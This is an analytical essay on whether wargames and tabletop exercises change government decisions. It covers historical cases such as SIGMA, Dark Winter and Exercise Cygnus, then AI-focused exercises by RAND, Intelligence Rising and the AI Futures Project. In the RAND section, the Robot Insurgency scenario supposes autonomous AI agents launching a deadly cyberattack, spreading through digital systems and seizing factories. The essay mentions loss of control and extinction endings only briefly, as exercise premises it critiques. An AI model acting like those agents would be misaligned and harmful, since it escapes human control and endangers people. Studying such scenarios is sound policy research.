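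Downes-Martin (2009), in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, argues that a wargame can never provide evidence for something, only against it, because it follows a single path through an enormous number of possible decisions. Taken literally, this can't be right. If a defeat would count against a plan, surviving a game in which defeat was possible must count for it, at least slightly. But he is right about the imbalance, since one failure can reveal a specific hole in a plan, while one success leaves almost every other path untried.

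The theft game is evidence against the existing agencies if they failed through their own decisions and not because the script required it. But nobody played the new office, so its weaknesses had no chance to appear. Downes-Martin wants games to compare the weaknesses of the alternatives for this reason. Most proposals look good to people who have just spent three hours watching the current arrangement fail.

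Downes-Martin also doubts how well players understand themselves. The newer the subject, the fewer experts there are, and people who know little tend to overrate what they know. In one game, several players claimed world-class expertise in twenty or more novel concepts. He cites research showing that people can't reliably work out how they would have decided with different information, which is more or less what a game about the future asks them to do. So a former minister who says "I now know that I would need this office" is sincere, but he isn't well placed to know that. Downes-Martin suggests studying how players interpreted or misread the information they had, and paying less attention to their decisions.

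The benefits that players report often don't depend on the scenario being likely. The political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran crisis games at MIT from the late 1950s, surveyed several hundred officials who had taken part. A Horse of Peas reproduces an extract from a 1984 journal forum in which he reports that they found "role-exchange" most useful, as when military officers had to act as civilians. That benefit is plausible. Bloomfield also pointed out that the designer makes the controlling prediction before play starts, by choosing the situation that the players will face.

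The working group of Downes-Martin and colleagues likewise treated what participants gain as separate from whether a game is valid. It recommended immersing players in the scenario and correcting unintended lessons before players leave. Both are good advice, but immersion makes wrong lessons stick as well as right ones, so organisers who immerse players without correcting those lessons may do harm.

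### Gaps that are really there

Organisers can fairly reply that players sometimes change their minds because they have learned something true, not only because a story gripped them. In *How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises*, Zwarts and Palicka of RAND Europe say that wargames let governments uncover gaps in their systems. In the theft game, the players' confusion over who can order a shutdown may be real even though the theft is invented. If it is, they have good reason to worry more afterwards.

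A player in the early crisis games, interviewed by WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, recalled learning again and again that promptness often mattered more than scale. A platoon available within twenty-four hours could do a lot to confront Soviet forces. If none could arrive in that time, the players needed a company, and if no company could arrive within seventy-two hours, they needed an even larger force.

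That lesson has two parts, which deserve different amounts of trust. A staff officer can check whether the army could get a platoon there within a day. Whether a platoon would have been enough to make the Soviets hesitate depended on the people playing the Soviets and on the umpires. Both parts would have felt equally like discoveries to the players, because they learned them in the same hour from the same events.

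The theft game mixes its lessons in the same way. A lawyer could settle the confusion over who can order a shutdown by reading the statutes the next morning. The players' impression of how much that confusion would matter in a real theft depends on whoever ruled on the shutdown in the game. The designers set the likelihood of a theft, so the players learned nothing about it.

Even the checkable part needs some care, because the players may not know things that the government does. They may be retired, or playing a job they have never held, and they usually come without their staff, files or legal adviser. A former deputy secretary who can't say who has the authority may have had an assistant who could have told her. The official should therefore have someone ask the agencies before she treats the question as a gap. If they can't answer either, she has learned about a real gap from the exercise,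 not just been persuaded by its storytelling.

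## Past exercises whose effect on decisions can be traced

Even when agencies confirm that a gap is real, insiders find it hard to tell whether exercises lead anyone to close it. In GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of American military wargaming, officials say it is difficult to link any one game to a specific policy outcome. They say that games should run in series, alongside live exercises and computer models, and that nobody should justify a major decision with a single game. Combining games with other evidence is good practice, but it also lets organisers claim influence that no outsider can check. For example, the US Space Force says its Schriever games shaped national space policy, and GAO repeats the claim without citing a document that connects a game to the policy.

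A few exercises outside AI left enough documents or testimony to try the four-part test, which runs from the decision owner's earlier position to the rival explanations. Besides *informed* and *legitimated*, they show two other outcomes. In the *ignored* cases, a government had relevant evidence from an exercise but did not change course. The outcome is *undecidable* when documents are missing or too many other things could explain a change. The labels apply to decisions, so one exercise can have two.

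| Exercise | Decision at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, 1964 | Bombing North Vietnam | Ignored |
| Proud Prophet, 1983 | US plans for nuclear war | Undecidable |
| Dark Winter, 2001 | Vaccinating Americans against smallpox | Undecidable |
| Cygnus, 2016 | Repairing Britain's pandemic defences | Ignored |
| Cygnus, 2016 | Drafting emergency legislation | Probably informed |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Repairing American pandemic defences | Ignored |
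| House committee's Taiwan game, 2023 | Recommending more military support for Taiwan | Legitimated |

### SIGMA and the bombing of North Vietnam

In the spring of 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were debating whether to bomb North Vietnam. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued that a government backing an insurgency would stop if it faced limited attacks and the threat of worse. On 17 March, Johnson approved preparations that would allow graduated strikes to begin at 30 days' notice. He hadn't decided to launch them, but the administration was already leaning toward them before the year's first wargame.

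Three weeks later the Pentagon tested the idea in a four-day game, described in the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* (1964). Three teams of about 15 people played the United States with South Vietnam, North Vietnam with the Viet Cong (the communist insurgents in the South), and China, while a control team judged their moves. The American team bombed the North, which responded by sending more troops south. In the end the Americans could either widen the war and risk fighting China, or back down and lose credibility. Bombing failed again in September, when the agency ran Sigma II with more senior players, including McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force.

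Nobody has found a change in Johnson's position that a game could explain. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found no evidence that the results ever got past Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, to the president. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked his boss why the government was contemplating air strikes when a game had just shown that they wouldn't work. He apparently got no answer. In October he sent senior colleagues a long memorandum with four options, including a political settlement. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, nobody formally discussed it until 7 November, four days after Johnson won the election. By then a working group had been assigned to recommend how to expand the war, not whether to. Sustained bombing began in March 1965.

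LeMay, Bundy and McNamara dismissed the games as biased, and one complaint was that they gave airpower too little weight. The complaint is worth considering because whoever plays the enemy largely decides how much bombing it can take. In the Hoover Institution's 2024 panel discussion *To War or Not to War*, Schneider says that several people on the North Vietnamese team had commissioned or heard a RAND study which found the Viet Cong highly motivated. If so, the game and the study weren't independent evidence. But Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work in the region, said on the same panel that RAND briefed the Pentagon after the naval clashes in the Gulf of Tonkin that August. The findings therefore can't have shaped the April game and may have come too late for September's.

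The panel's historians disagreed about why the games had so little effect. H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, thinks the results were unwelcome to Johnson while he was trying to win an election. Mark Moyar thinks Johnson expected an awful war but believed that losing South Vietnam, and then its neighbours, would be worse. If Moyar is right, no result of a game about bombing could have changed Johnson's choice to fight. The games did bear on how to fight, and the administration adopted almost exactly the graduated bombing that the players had tried. Moyar also objects that the games hardly tested the heavy, sudden campaign the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted. That objection is fair, but it doesn't excuse choosing the option that had failed twice.

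Schneider suspects that the games also served to keep the Joint Chiefs busy. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and another Johnson adviser, later called the planning of that spring an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act. Bundy was describing the planning as a whole, so Schneider's idea about the games is plausible but unconfirmed. The organisers of the 1965 game had arranged several hours with senior officials to present their findings but got only 30 minutes. Johnson announced a large troop increase while that game was still running.

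Even the evidence that the games changed individual minds is mixed. Schneider and Ganz name Ball and CIA director John McCone as players who lost confidence in bombing. Yet in late May 1964, weeks after the first game, McCone argued that air attacks on North Vietnam might be conclusive.

The SIGMA games are famous largely because, in hindsight, they seemed to predict what happened in Vietnam. Kempster (1985) was already presenting Sigma II as prophecy in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*. In that game, American Marines landed in Vietnam on a date within two weeks of the real landing. The match is less surprising than it sounds, since some of the people choosing America's moves in the game were also advising on the real ones. Schneider, in the Hoover Institution's (2024) account of the panel, warns against judging a game by whether it predicted the future.

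### Proud Prophet and nuclear planning

For about two weeks in June 1983, American officers and officials played out a war with the Soviet Union. The players included a decision owner, Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger. Paul Bracken, a political scientist who served as the game's chronicler, describes it in *The Second Nuclear Age*. Players tried out ideas current in Washington, such as limited nuclear strikes meant to shock the Soviet side into stopping. The Soviet team hit back each time, and the war ended in an exchange that killed hundreds of millions of people. Bracken says this outcome shocked officials into dropping these ideas and talking more carefully about nuclear war.

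He was there, and he names the ideas that the game discredited, which makes his account more specific than most claims of influence. American officials did talk less loosely about fighting a nuclear war in the following years.

The supporting documents are thin, though. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, says information about the game remains scarce and that the Pentagon released its after-action report only with heavy redactions. War Room relies mainly on Bracken, a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create and run the game, and a New York Times article. Bracken and Karber both worked on the exercise. Nobody has published a memo in which Weinberger says he changed a plan because of the game.

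There are also rival explanations. President Reagan was already saying in April 1982, more than a year before Proud Prophet, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In the autumn of 1983 he watched a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that left him depressed, and he learned that a NATO exercise had alarmed Moscow. The formal guidance also counts against Bracken's account, because the directive Reagan signed in 1981, which told planners to prepare to prevail in a prolonged nuclear war, stayed in force until 1997. Proud Prophet may still have changed how Weinberger thought or which options his staff took seriously, but outsiders can't tell without the redacted pages or his papers.

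### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

Dark Winter, the 2001 game about a smallpox attack, had a weakness that is easier to check. Former officials played through three simulated National Security Council meetings covering two weeks. According to the exercise script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), players learned of events through briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips, so the designers had settled the size of the outbreak before play began.

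The projected epidemic was so large mainly because the scenario assumed that each patient would infect ten others. If an attack infects 3,000 people, as it did in the scenario, and nobody stops the spread, the third round of transmission produces 3 million new cases at ten infections per patient, 81,000 at three, and 24,000 at two. The rate also determines how much vaccination a country needs. In the standard formula, an outbreak dies out once a share 1 − 1/R of the population is immune, where R is the number of people each patient infects. That share is 90% when R is ten and 50% when R is two.

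According to *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006), the designers took their premises largely from a 1972 smallpox outbreak in Yugoslavia but left out the social conditions in which it spread. Researchers at the CDC, the American public health agency, looked at a wider set of outbreaks. Fox News' *Smallpox Attack Exaggerated*, a commentary hostile to the exercise, quotes their conclusion that an average transmission rate above two "cannot be demonstrated reliably". The CDC researchers also reported that twelve unvaccinated people had met the last natural case, in 1977, face to face, and none of them fell ill.

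The designers had a reasonable defence. Scientific American pointed out that the historical data came from Africa before 1977, and that the virus might behave differently in modern cities where hardly anyone is immune. But an uncertain transmission rate is a reason to run the game at several values, not to choose a high one. In Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise that some of the same researchers helped organise, each patient infected about three people. One organiser said in Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* that the problem was big enough with conservative estimates.

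In December 2002 the US government announced that it would offer smallpox vaccination to 10.5 million people in phases, mostly health and emergency workers. Fewer than 40,000 civilians accepted. Scientific American said that the plan rested partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, and described Dark Winter as the gravest of the scenarios, which is some evidence that the game influenced the plan. However, the government had ordered 40 million doses of new vaccine in 2000, the year before the game. The September 11 attacks, the anthrax letters and preparations for war with Iraq, which American officials suspected of holding the virus, all came after the game, and any of them could have led to a vaccination plan.

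We therefore can't tell whether Dark Winter influenced the decision. If a memo turned up that justified the programme by the game's casualty figures, those figures would have misled its readers, because the players' choices had no bearing on how contagious smallpox is. The organisers now seem to accept this, since the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* page describes the modelling inputs as fictional and the exercise as a training resource.

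### Two rehearsals for a pandemic

In October 2016 some 950 people in Britain spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe flu pandemic. Its report found that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Dan Peters's *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector* quotes that finding and reports evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that central government had kept the lessons from local councils, which would have had to act on many of them. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, seven months after the first lockdowns began.

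The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard 68 witnesses on the state of planning before Covid-19, according to NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 report* (2024). The Inquiry's own *Module 1* (2024) discusses the follow-up to pandemic exercises under the heading "A lack of action". Action was lacking partly because the government had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

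Officials did finish one piece of work after Cygnus, a draft of emergency legislation for a flu pandemic, which the government used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Of these exercises, Cygnus comes closest to a documented case of informing a decision, because no draft existed before it and the new one dealt with problems that had come up in play. This fits well with Carol Weiss's view that commissioned studies mostly affect small decisions, since drafting a bill costs far less than stockpiling equipment or finding thousands of care workers.

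Even if officials had acted on every lesson from Cygnus, they would have been prepared for flu rather than Covid-19. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports criticism that the government used a flu plan to respond to Covid-19. Sally Davies, the former chief medical officer, said she regretted this. A flu exercise was unlikely to show how badly the country would need mass testing.

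The American equivalent was Crimson Contagion, which the Department of Health and Human Services ran in 2019. It had four events, starting with an internal tabletop in January and ending in August with a four-day functional exercise, where staff practised their real jobs in an invented emergency (City of Chicago, 2019). In the scenario, a new flu spread from China and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. More than a dozen federal agencies took part, along with several states and hospitals. According to HuffPost, summarising a New York Times investigation, a draft assessment found the country unprepared, and the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. The final report, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), became public in September 2020 through a freedom of information request.

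The criticism of the administration is somewhat overstated. The last event took place only about five months before the first American Covid-19 case, which was enough time to fix a phone list or settle who was in charge but not to rebuild mask manufacturing. The finding also wasn't new, so it added little for anyone who already knew that the country was unprepared. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) concluded that experts inside and outside government had warned of planning deficiencies for decades.

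That makes inaction harder to excuse, but it also shows why another exercise was unlikely to fix it. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) compared the reports of earlier exercises with what went wrong during Covid-19 and found that agencies did not routinely work together to follow up on the results and look for common causes. Real outbreaks had drawn a stronger response. Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a reprint of the Times investigation, reports that Congress voted $5.4 billion for the Ebola response under President Obama.

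### The House committee's war over Taiwan

On 19 April 2023, members of the US House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party played out a Chinese attack on Taiwan in 2027. A member of President Biden's transition team ran the game, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, suggested adding an economic side to it. According to the committee's *Congress Simulates Attack on Taiwan by Chinese Communist Party* (2023), deterrence failed in the game, China struck American positions in Okinawa and Guam, and the American side sank 80 Chinese ships in six days.

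The next day, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman, said in the committee's press release, *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi lead committee members in wargame on CCP invasion of Taiwan*, that the game "stressed the need to take action to deter CCP aggression" and to arm Taiwan. Five weeks later the committee unanimously adopted *Ten for Taiwan* (2023), a report with ten findings and matching recommendations. It found that American bases in the region needed strengthening and that resupplying Taiwan in a crisis would be difficult. The meeting's transcript (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023) shows that members wanted proposals that could go into that year's defence bill.

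The dates suggest that the game influenced the committee, and the finding about bases matches China's opening strike in the game, but both may have other explanations. Gallagher had argued in print since early 2022 that the United States must move fast to prevent an invasion, and many analysts, including those behind the CSIS think tank's Taiwan games, had already called for better protected bases. The game also couldn't test the committee's main claim, because it started with a Chinese attack and so couldn't show whether more weapons would have prevented one.

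So the game legitimated the recommendations, though it was a mild and fairly open case. The committee staged it in front of news cameras and was open about not being neutral on Taiwan. At the May meeting, a speaker listed it as one of several inputs, along with a meeting with Taiwan's president and extensive written testimony. The vote was unanimous in a divided Congress, and playing together for an evening may have increased buy-in, but there is no record of how members would have voted without the game. Some of them may also have learned a good deal, especially about sanctions.

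### Why officials so often ignore exercises

Officials can usually shelve a result without refuting it. Sometimes the result never reaches the person with authority, as seems to have happened with Johnson, or the people who would do the work, as with Britain's councils. GAO found that the Pentagon doesn't record some of its wargame results. The Pentagon agreed with all ten recommendations GAO made in 2023, but as of December 2025 GAO listed seven as still open, including one to set standards for reporting and sharing wargame data. The three that GAO had closed all concerned education and qualifications for wargamers.

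Readers of an exercise's results can nearly always find an assumption to reject. LeMay could blame the weight given to airpower, and a critic of Dark Winter could point to the transmission rate. Such doubts are often reasonable. Officials told GAO that contractors have a financial reason to please the sponsor, and staff at one military command described an aerospace company's game that may have been promoting systems the company sold. A busy official who can't tell a fair game from a sales pitch will discount both, so rigged exercises also make honest ones easier to dismiss.

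Acting on an exercise's findings usually takes money or staff, and preparing for a crisis that hasn't happened tends to lose out to an election or a departure from the European Union. Findings like "the country is unprepared" make delay easier because they don't tell anyone which choice to make. In these cases, nobody had to respond to the findings in public either. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry wants governments to be required to publish their findings within three months of a pandemic exercise and an action plan within six. The UK Government (2025) has issued progress updates on regular exercises and on publishing their lessons.

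These cases suggest that exercises do not easily sway decisions. SIGMA failed to do so despite having senior players, repeated runs and a consistent result. Schneider and Ganz conclude that people are likely to ignore, suppress or discredit games that conflict with what they already want. They add that, as of September 2024, the recent, heavily publicized games about Taiwan had not led the United States to build up its munitions stocks.

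These exercises are not a fair sample. Historians and inquiries sought out SIGMA, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion because disasters followed. Nobody holds an inquiry into an exercise about a danger that never arrived, or one whose lessons a department quietly adopted. We also can't tell from these cases how often officials ignore exercises, only that they can ignore strong ones. Five years into a Pentagon campaign to revive wargaming, War on the Rocks complained that nobody knew whether the department's games were working.

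The record also fits a narrower worry, that an exercise may fail to move a reluctant official and still be very useful to a willing one. According to the Joint Chiefs' planning guidance, which GAO quotes, wargames and experiments "provide objective substantiation" and "improve the credibility of analysis". This mostly helps people who already have something to substantiate. If officials shelve the games they dislike and cite the ones they like, legislators and the public will mostly hear about games that support their governments' positions. The House committee talked about its game the next morning, while Britain took four years to publish the Cygnus report.

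## AI exercises run by research groups

Most AI exercises are too recent for a historian or a public inquiry to have examined them, so outsiders depend largely on what the organisers publish. Among research groups, RAND appears to have run the most exercises.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's exercises. Ten to 16 players spend two hours as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players on an AI crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drafted, then recommend a course to the president. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they advise the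 president again. Players don't have to prepare, so RAND can run a scenario with many different groups.

In October 2025, Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with about 13 players per run and more than 1,400 player hours in total. By 2026, RAND put the number of runs in the hundreds.

RAND's staff write the second turn beforehand, and players get the same one whatever they recommended in the first. That makes the exercise a tabletop by the usual definitions, although RAND also calls it a game. If the players order a shutdown of every delivery robot in the country, nobody rules on whether this stops the attack, so the exercise can show what people ask for in a crisis but not whether it would help.

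### Who played Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times in two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, an unknown attacker has launched a huge cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried it out. The agents have spread through the world's digital systems and begun taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

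Smith and colleagues give the make-up of each group. "Principals" here are people who hold or have held very senior government posts.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
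| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts. The third run had one person with government experience and nine junior analysts, although the report's text describes every group as including principals. The fourth run had only current and former officials.

The players' experience affects how much weight some of the conclusions deserve. Players said that the government had little ability to shut down networked machines and hadn't done the thinking needed to plan for it, but a junior analyst at a research institute has little way of knowing what plans exist in classified files. Smith and colleagues often say how many groups raised a point but not which ones, so a reader can't tell whether the officials in the fourth run were as pessimistic as the analysts in the third. The claims are still useful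 as questions for the agencies, which could answer most of them in a week.

### What the Robot Insurgency runs could have concluded

RAND's leading finding is that the government needs to be able to identify an attacker quickly. The exercise's designers had withheld the attacker's identity and listed how to respond to this uncertainty among the first turn's decisions, so players could hardly have avoided the subject. Because the scenario also stipulated that the government was struggling to attribute the attack, players would have asked for better attribution even if the real agencies were very good at it.

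The players' reasons are more useful than the finding because an official can assess them without trusting the exercise. If China had launched the attack, the players regarded it as an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to head off China around Taiwan. If terrorists had launched it, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had acted on its own, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States can't easily mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess about who was responsible could be disastrous.

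Players also named "no-regret" steps, which they would take whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The more such steps there are, the less a government loses by not knowing the culprit on the first day. The main finding would be more persuasive if RAND had asked players to weigh these steps against identifying the culprit, for example by giving them money for only one.

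Players in the exercise had to say which issues they were trying to make sense of, which capabilities they wished they had, and which playbooks (ready-made response plans) somebody should write. Smith and colleagues reported seven issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. Players had no budget, so they did not have to give up backup systems for food and finance to pay for an attribution team. The notetakers also recorded needs that the discussion only implied. Players could have said that existing plans were good enough, but nothing in the format prompted them to, and the second turn made it a strange thing to say.

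Smith and colleagues write that they chose to "lean into" the loss of control of AI in their scenario because, although nobody knows how it might happen, people often describe the potential damage as very large. That is a good reason to study the response to such a crisis, but the choices of fifty players can't show how likely it is.

RAND started the project itself and funded it with its own income and gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, several of whom are well-known funders of work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, and the results give little reason to doubt it. Someone campaigning to restrain AI companies would want the players to call for licences or limits on development, but none of the 19 items on RAND's lists is of that kind.

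The design may explain why. In RAND's exercises of the 1990s, every group ended with a "Day Before" step, in which it discussed how to prevent the crisis. The AI version includes that step only in some runs. Smith and colleagues think that American policy on AGI will probably develop through crises and incidents, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly in advance. They may be right, but an exercise designed on that assumption will mostly produce ideas for responding to crises, so its lists are not evidence that prevention matters less.

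RAND's planned follow-up work would address some of these objections. Smith and colleagues propose rerunning the scenario with players who can analyse and attribute the attack quickly, to see how far that "might, or might not" help them. If these groups argued just as much and chose no better, attribution would look less urgent. That result would be more informative than repeating the original scenario, in which players can only notice that they lack the ability.

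### Different crises, different shopping lists

RAND's other reports show how closely players' requests follow the crisis they are given. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months and an American company that says it has already done so. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 players faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. RAND Europe ran exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In the scenario described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), criminals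 misuse a model whose developer the players' own government has funded.

| Scenario | Runs | What players faced | A leading request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Claims about AGI that they couldn't verify | Government capacity to understand advanced AI |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | An attack by an unknown party | Rapid attribution |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | A pandemic | Biological surveillance and early warning |
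| European exercises | 3 | A dangerous model that only its developer could assess | Independent capacity to evaluate AI |

All of these requests are sensible, but the exercises don't help a minister who can fund only one decide which to choose, because each scenario creates the shortage that its players then ask someone to fill.

RAND plans to combine results across scenarios, and a request that recurred in very different crises would deserve more weight. One candidate is the ability of governments to evaluate AI systems themselves, which players wanted in Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and the European exercises. But all three plots depend on a technical fact that the players don't have. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the European exercises, also exists to do such evaluations and presumably thought them valuable beforehand. A fairer comparison would include a crisis in which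 the technical facts are clear and the difficulty lies elsewhere, such as in a dispute between allies.

Two Moonshots is RAND's best evidence that its format doesn't push everyone to the same conclusion. Players who thought falling behind China was the greater danger wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. This resembles what RAND claimed its nuclear exercises of the 1990s provided, a map of the main schools of opinion. Such a map is useful to an official who has to win people over, but it doesn't show which school is right.

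*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent report and covers the most games. It draws on 26 that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. RAND funded the work itself and published the results on 16 November 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets.

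RAND's headline for the report is that economic disruption from AI "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond". The designers had modelled AI that causes profound economic disruption, so the scale of the disruption was an input to the games, just as the transmission rate was in Dark Winter. The report's summary more carefully presents the findings as what participants believe is necessary. The headline leaves out the participants and turns a belief they formed inside a severe scenario into a claim about the American economy. That claim may well be true, but 26 games that begin with the disruption provide little evidence for it.

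### Preparedness without prediction

RAND responds to such complaints by saying that the exercises are meant to prepare participants, not to predict events. This is a good answer to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. A deputy secretary who has already thought about an attack by AI agents will probably waste less time if one happens, and that benefit doesn't depend on how likely the particular attack in the exercise is.

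RAND's exercises are less helpful to whoever has to pay for the preparations. No government can buy everything on RAND's lists for nine different crises, so somebody has to predict which crises are more likely and which purchases would do the most good. The exercises leave both predictions to the reader.

Girven credits the runs with more than preparedness, describing them as a "growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI. Notes from dozens of sessions could support that by showing what groups overlook or how quickly they settle on a plan. RAND's claim that the games help to "inform responsive policies" needs different evidence, such as a policy they informed, but RAND doesn't name one. No known law, budget or directive seems to cite the games.

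The documentary test is hard to apply to the American exercises because they have no particular decision owner whose earlier and later positions could be compared. The lack of a paper trail is only weak evidence that nothing happened. Players in Robot Insurgency came from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies, and any of them could have gone back to work and changed a contingency plan without telling RAND. The European exercises had a better chance of influencing somebody with authority, since each had 15 to 20 senior officials play cabinet ministers. Shamir and colleagues list the officials' priorities, including agreed thresholds for declaring a national crisis, but no decision that any of them later made. RAND has the guest lists, and it would learn more about its influence from a short questionnaire a year after each event than from another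 after-action report.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is closer to a true wargame. Two teams usually play governments and two play technology companies, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing what the others are doing, and it can keep its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens based on each team's budget and its military, cyber and soft power, sometimes rolling dice. The results carry over into the next turn, and teams can surprise one another, which is what Schelling valued in games.

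*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games, with almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Stealing AI models or research secrets was among the most common moves. In the games, companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams tended to align by nationality, and good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate.

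These findings come from the memories of three people who designed the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. Each listed answers to three questions, and then they grouped the answers on virtual sticky notes. A fourth author led the session. The facilitators had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. The questions were also worded as if there were something to report, since one asked which insights about AI "need to be communicated to decision-makers and policymakers".

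Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of their exercises. They say that facilitators who helped to design the game were "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They recruited new facilitators through their own networks and compared notes throughout, so their recollections aren't independent. Most players were young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America, and many already worked on AI or were training to. All five conference games took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is common.

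The game is a much better test of some conclusions than of others. Players chose to steal from each other, so the frequency of theft is evidence of what people do in a race, although the rules make theft tempting by offering secret moves and a store of cyber power. The conclusion that races end badly without cooperation depends more on the facilitators, who decide how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be. The rules also include conditions under which every team loses. If a facilitator believes that a rushed system is probably unsafe, rushed systems will tend to cause disasters in the game.

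Levine's complaint about "ersatz people" applies strongly to the findings on China. The facilitators noticed that players representing the Chinese government tended to prioritize safe AI, and over the years they became more accepting of the idea that China might "win" the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. The facilitators also noticed that their players were more comfortable in Western roles, so the games mainly show how Europeans and Americans with an interest in AI imagine the Chinese government.

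The designers deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, so that players would conclude that real progress might be faster than they had expected. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report with chagrin that the faster pace turned out to be more accurate than those estimates. Players who went home expecting rapid progress were right, but the game had given them no evidence for this belief, because they would have had the same experience if real progress had stalled in 2021.

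Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as mainly a teaching tool, and one of its two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. It has few faults in that role. But the paper ends by suggesting that governments consider whether strict regulation might be necessary before there is scientific consensus, and look early at options for nationalising AI companies. The games weren't set up to compare these ideas with milder policies, so the case for them has to rest on other arguments.

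Teaching and inquiry also call for different responses to disagreement. Players often objected to a future in which one company grows rich enough to control everything. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this objection under the heading of common misconceptions, though they allow that the players may simply have been realistic about markets. A teacher would naturally ask why the class isn't convinced, but a researcher would record that informed people kept rejecting part of the scenario and ask whether it was wrong.

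The game may have changed its facilitators more than anyone else. They report that their worries about an AI race, and about war in particular, have "grown significantly". Koehler's review of research on imagining events predicts this, and no one spent more time imagining these races than the three people who ran them. They may also have learned something real about how races go wrong. They can't easily tell how much of the change came from learning and how much from imagining, which is a reason for someone else to run the game.

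Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that big changes in players' beliefs are possible, but they present this as an impression and refer to a separate study that would measure the effect with surveys and interviews. They don't report any decision that changed. The 38 games outside conferences included four for AI companies, two for insurers, seven for think tanks or charities, and many for students and trainees. The breakdown has no category for governments. If the game has influenced an important decision, it was most likely about security budgets at those AI companies, given how often players lost everything to theft.

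### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group also runs tabletop exercises on related scenarios and listed wargames among the influences on *AI 2027*. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, later described the outcome they would prefer, called Plan A. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, companies make their AI research public, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040.

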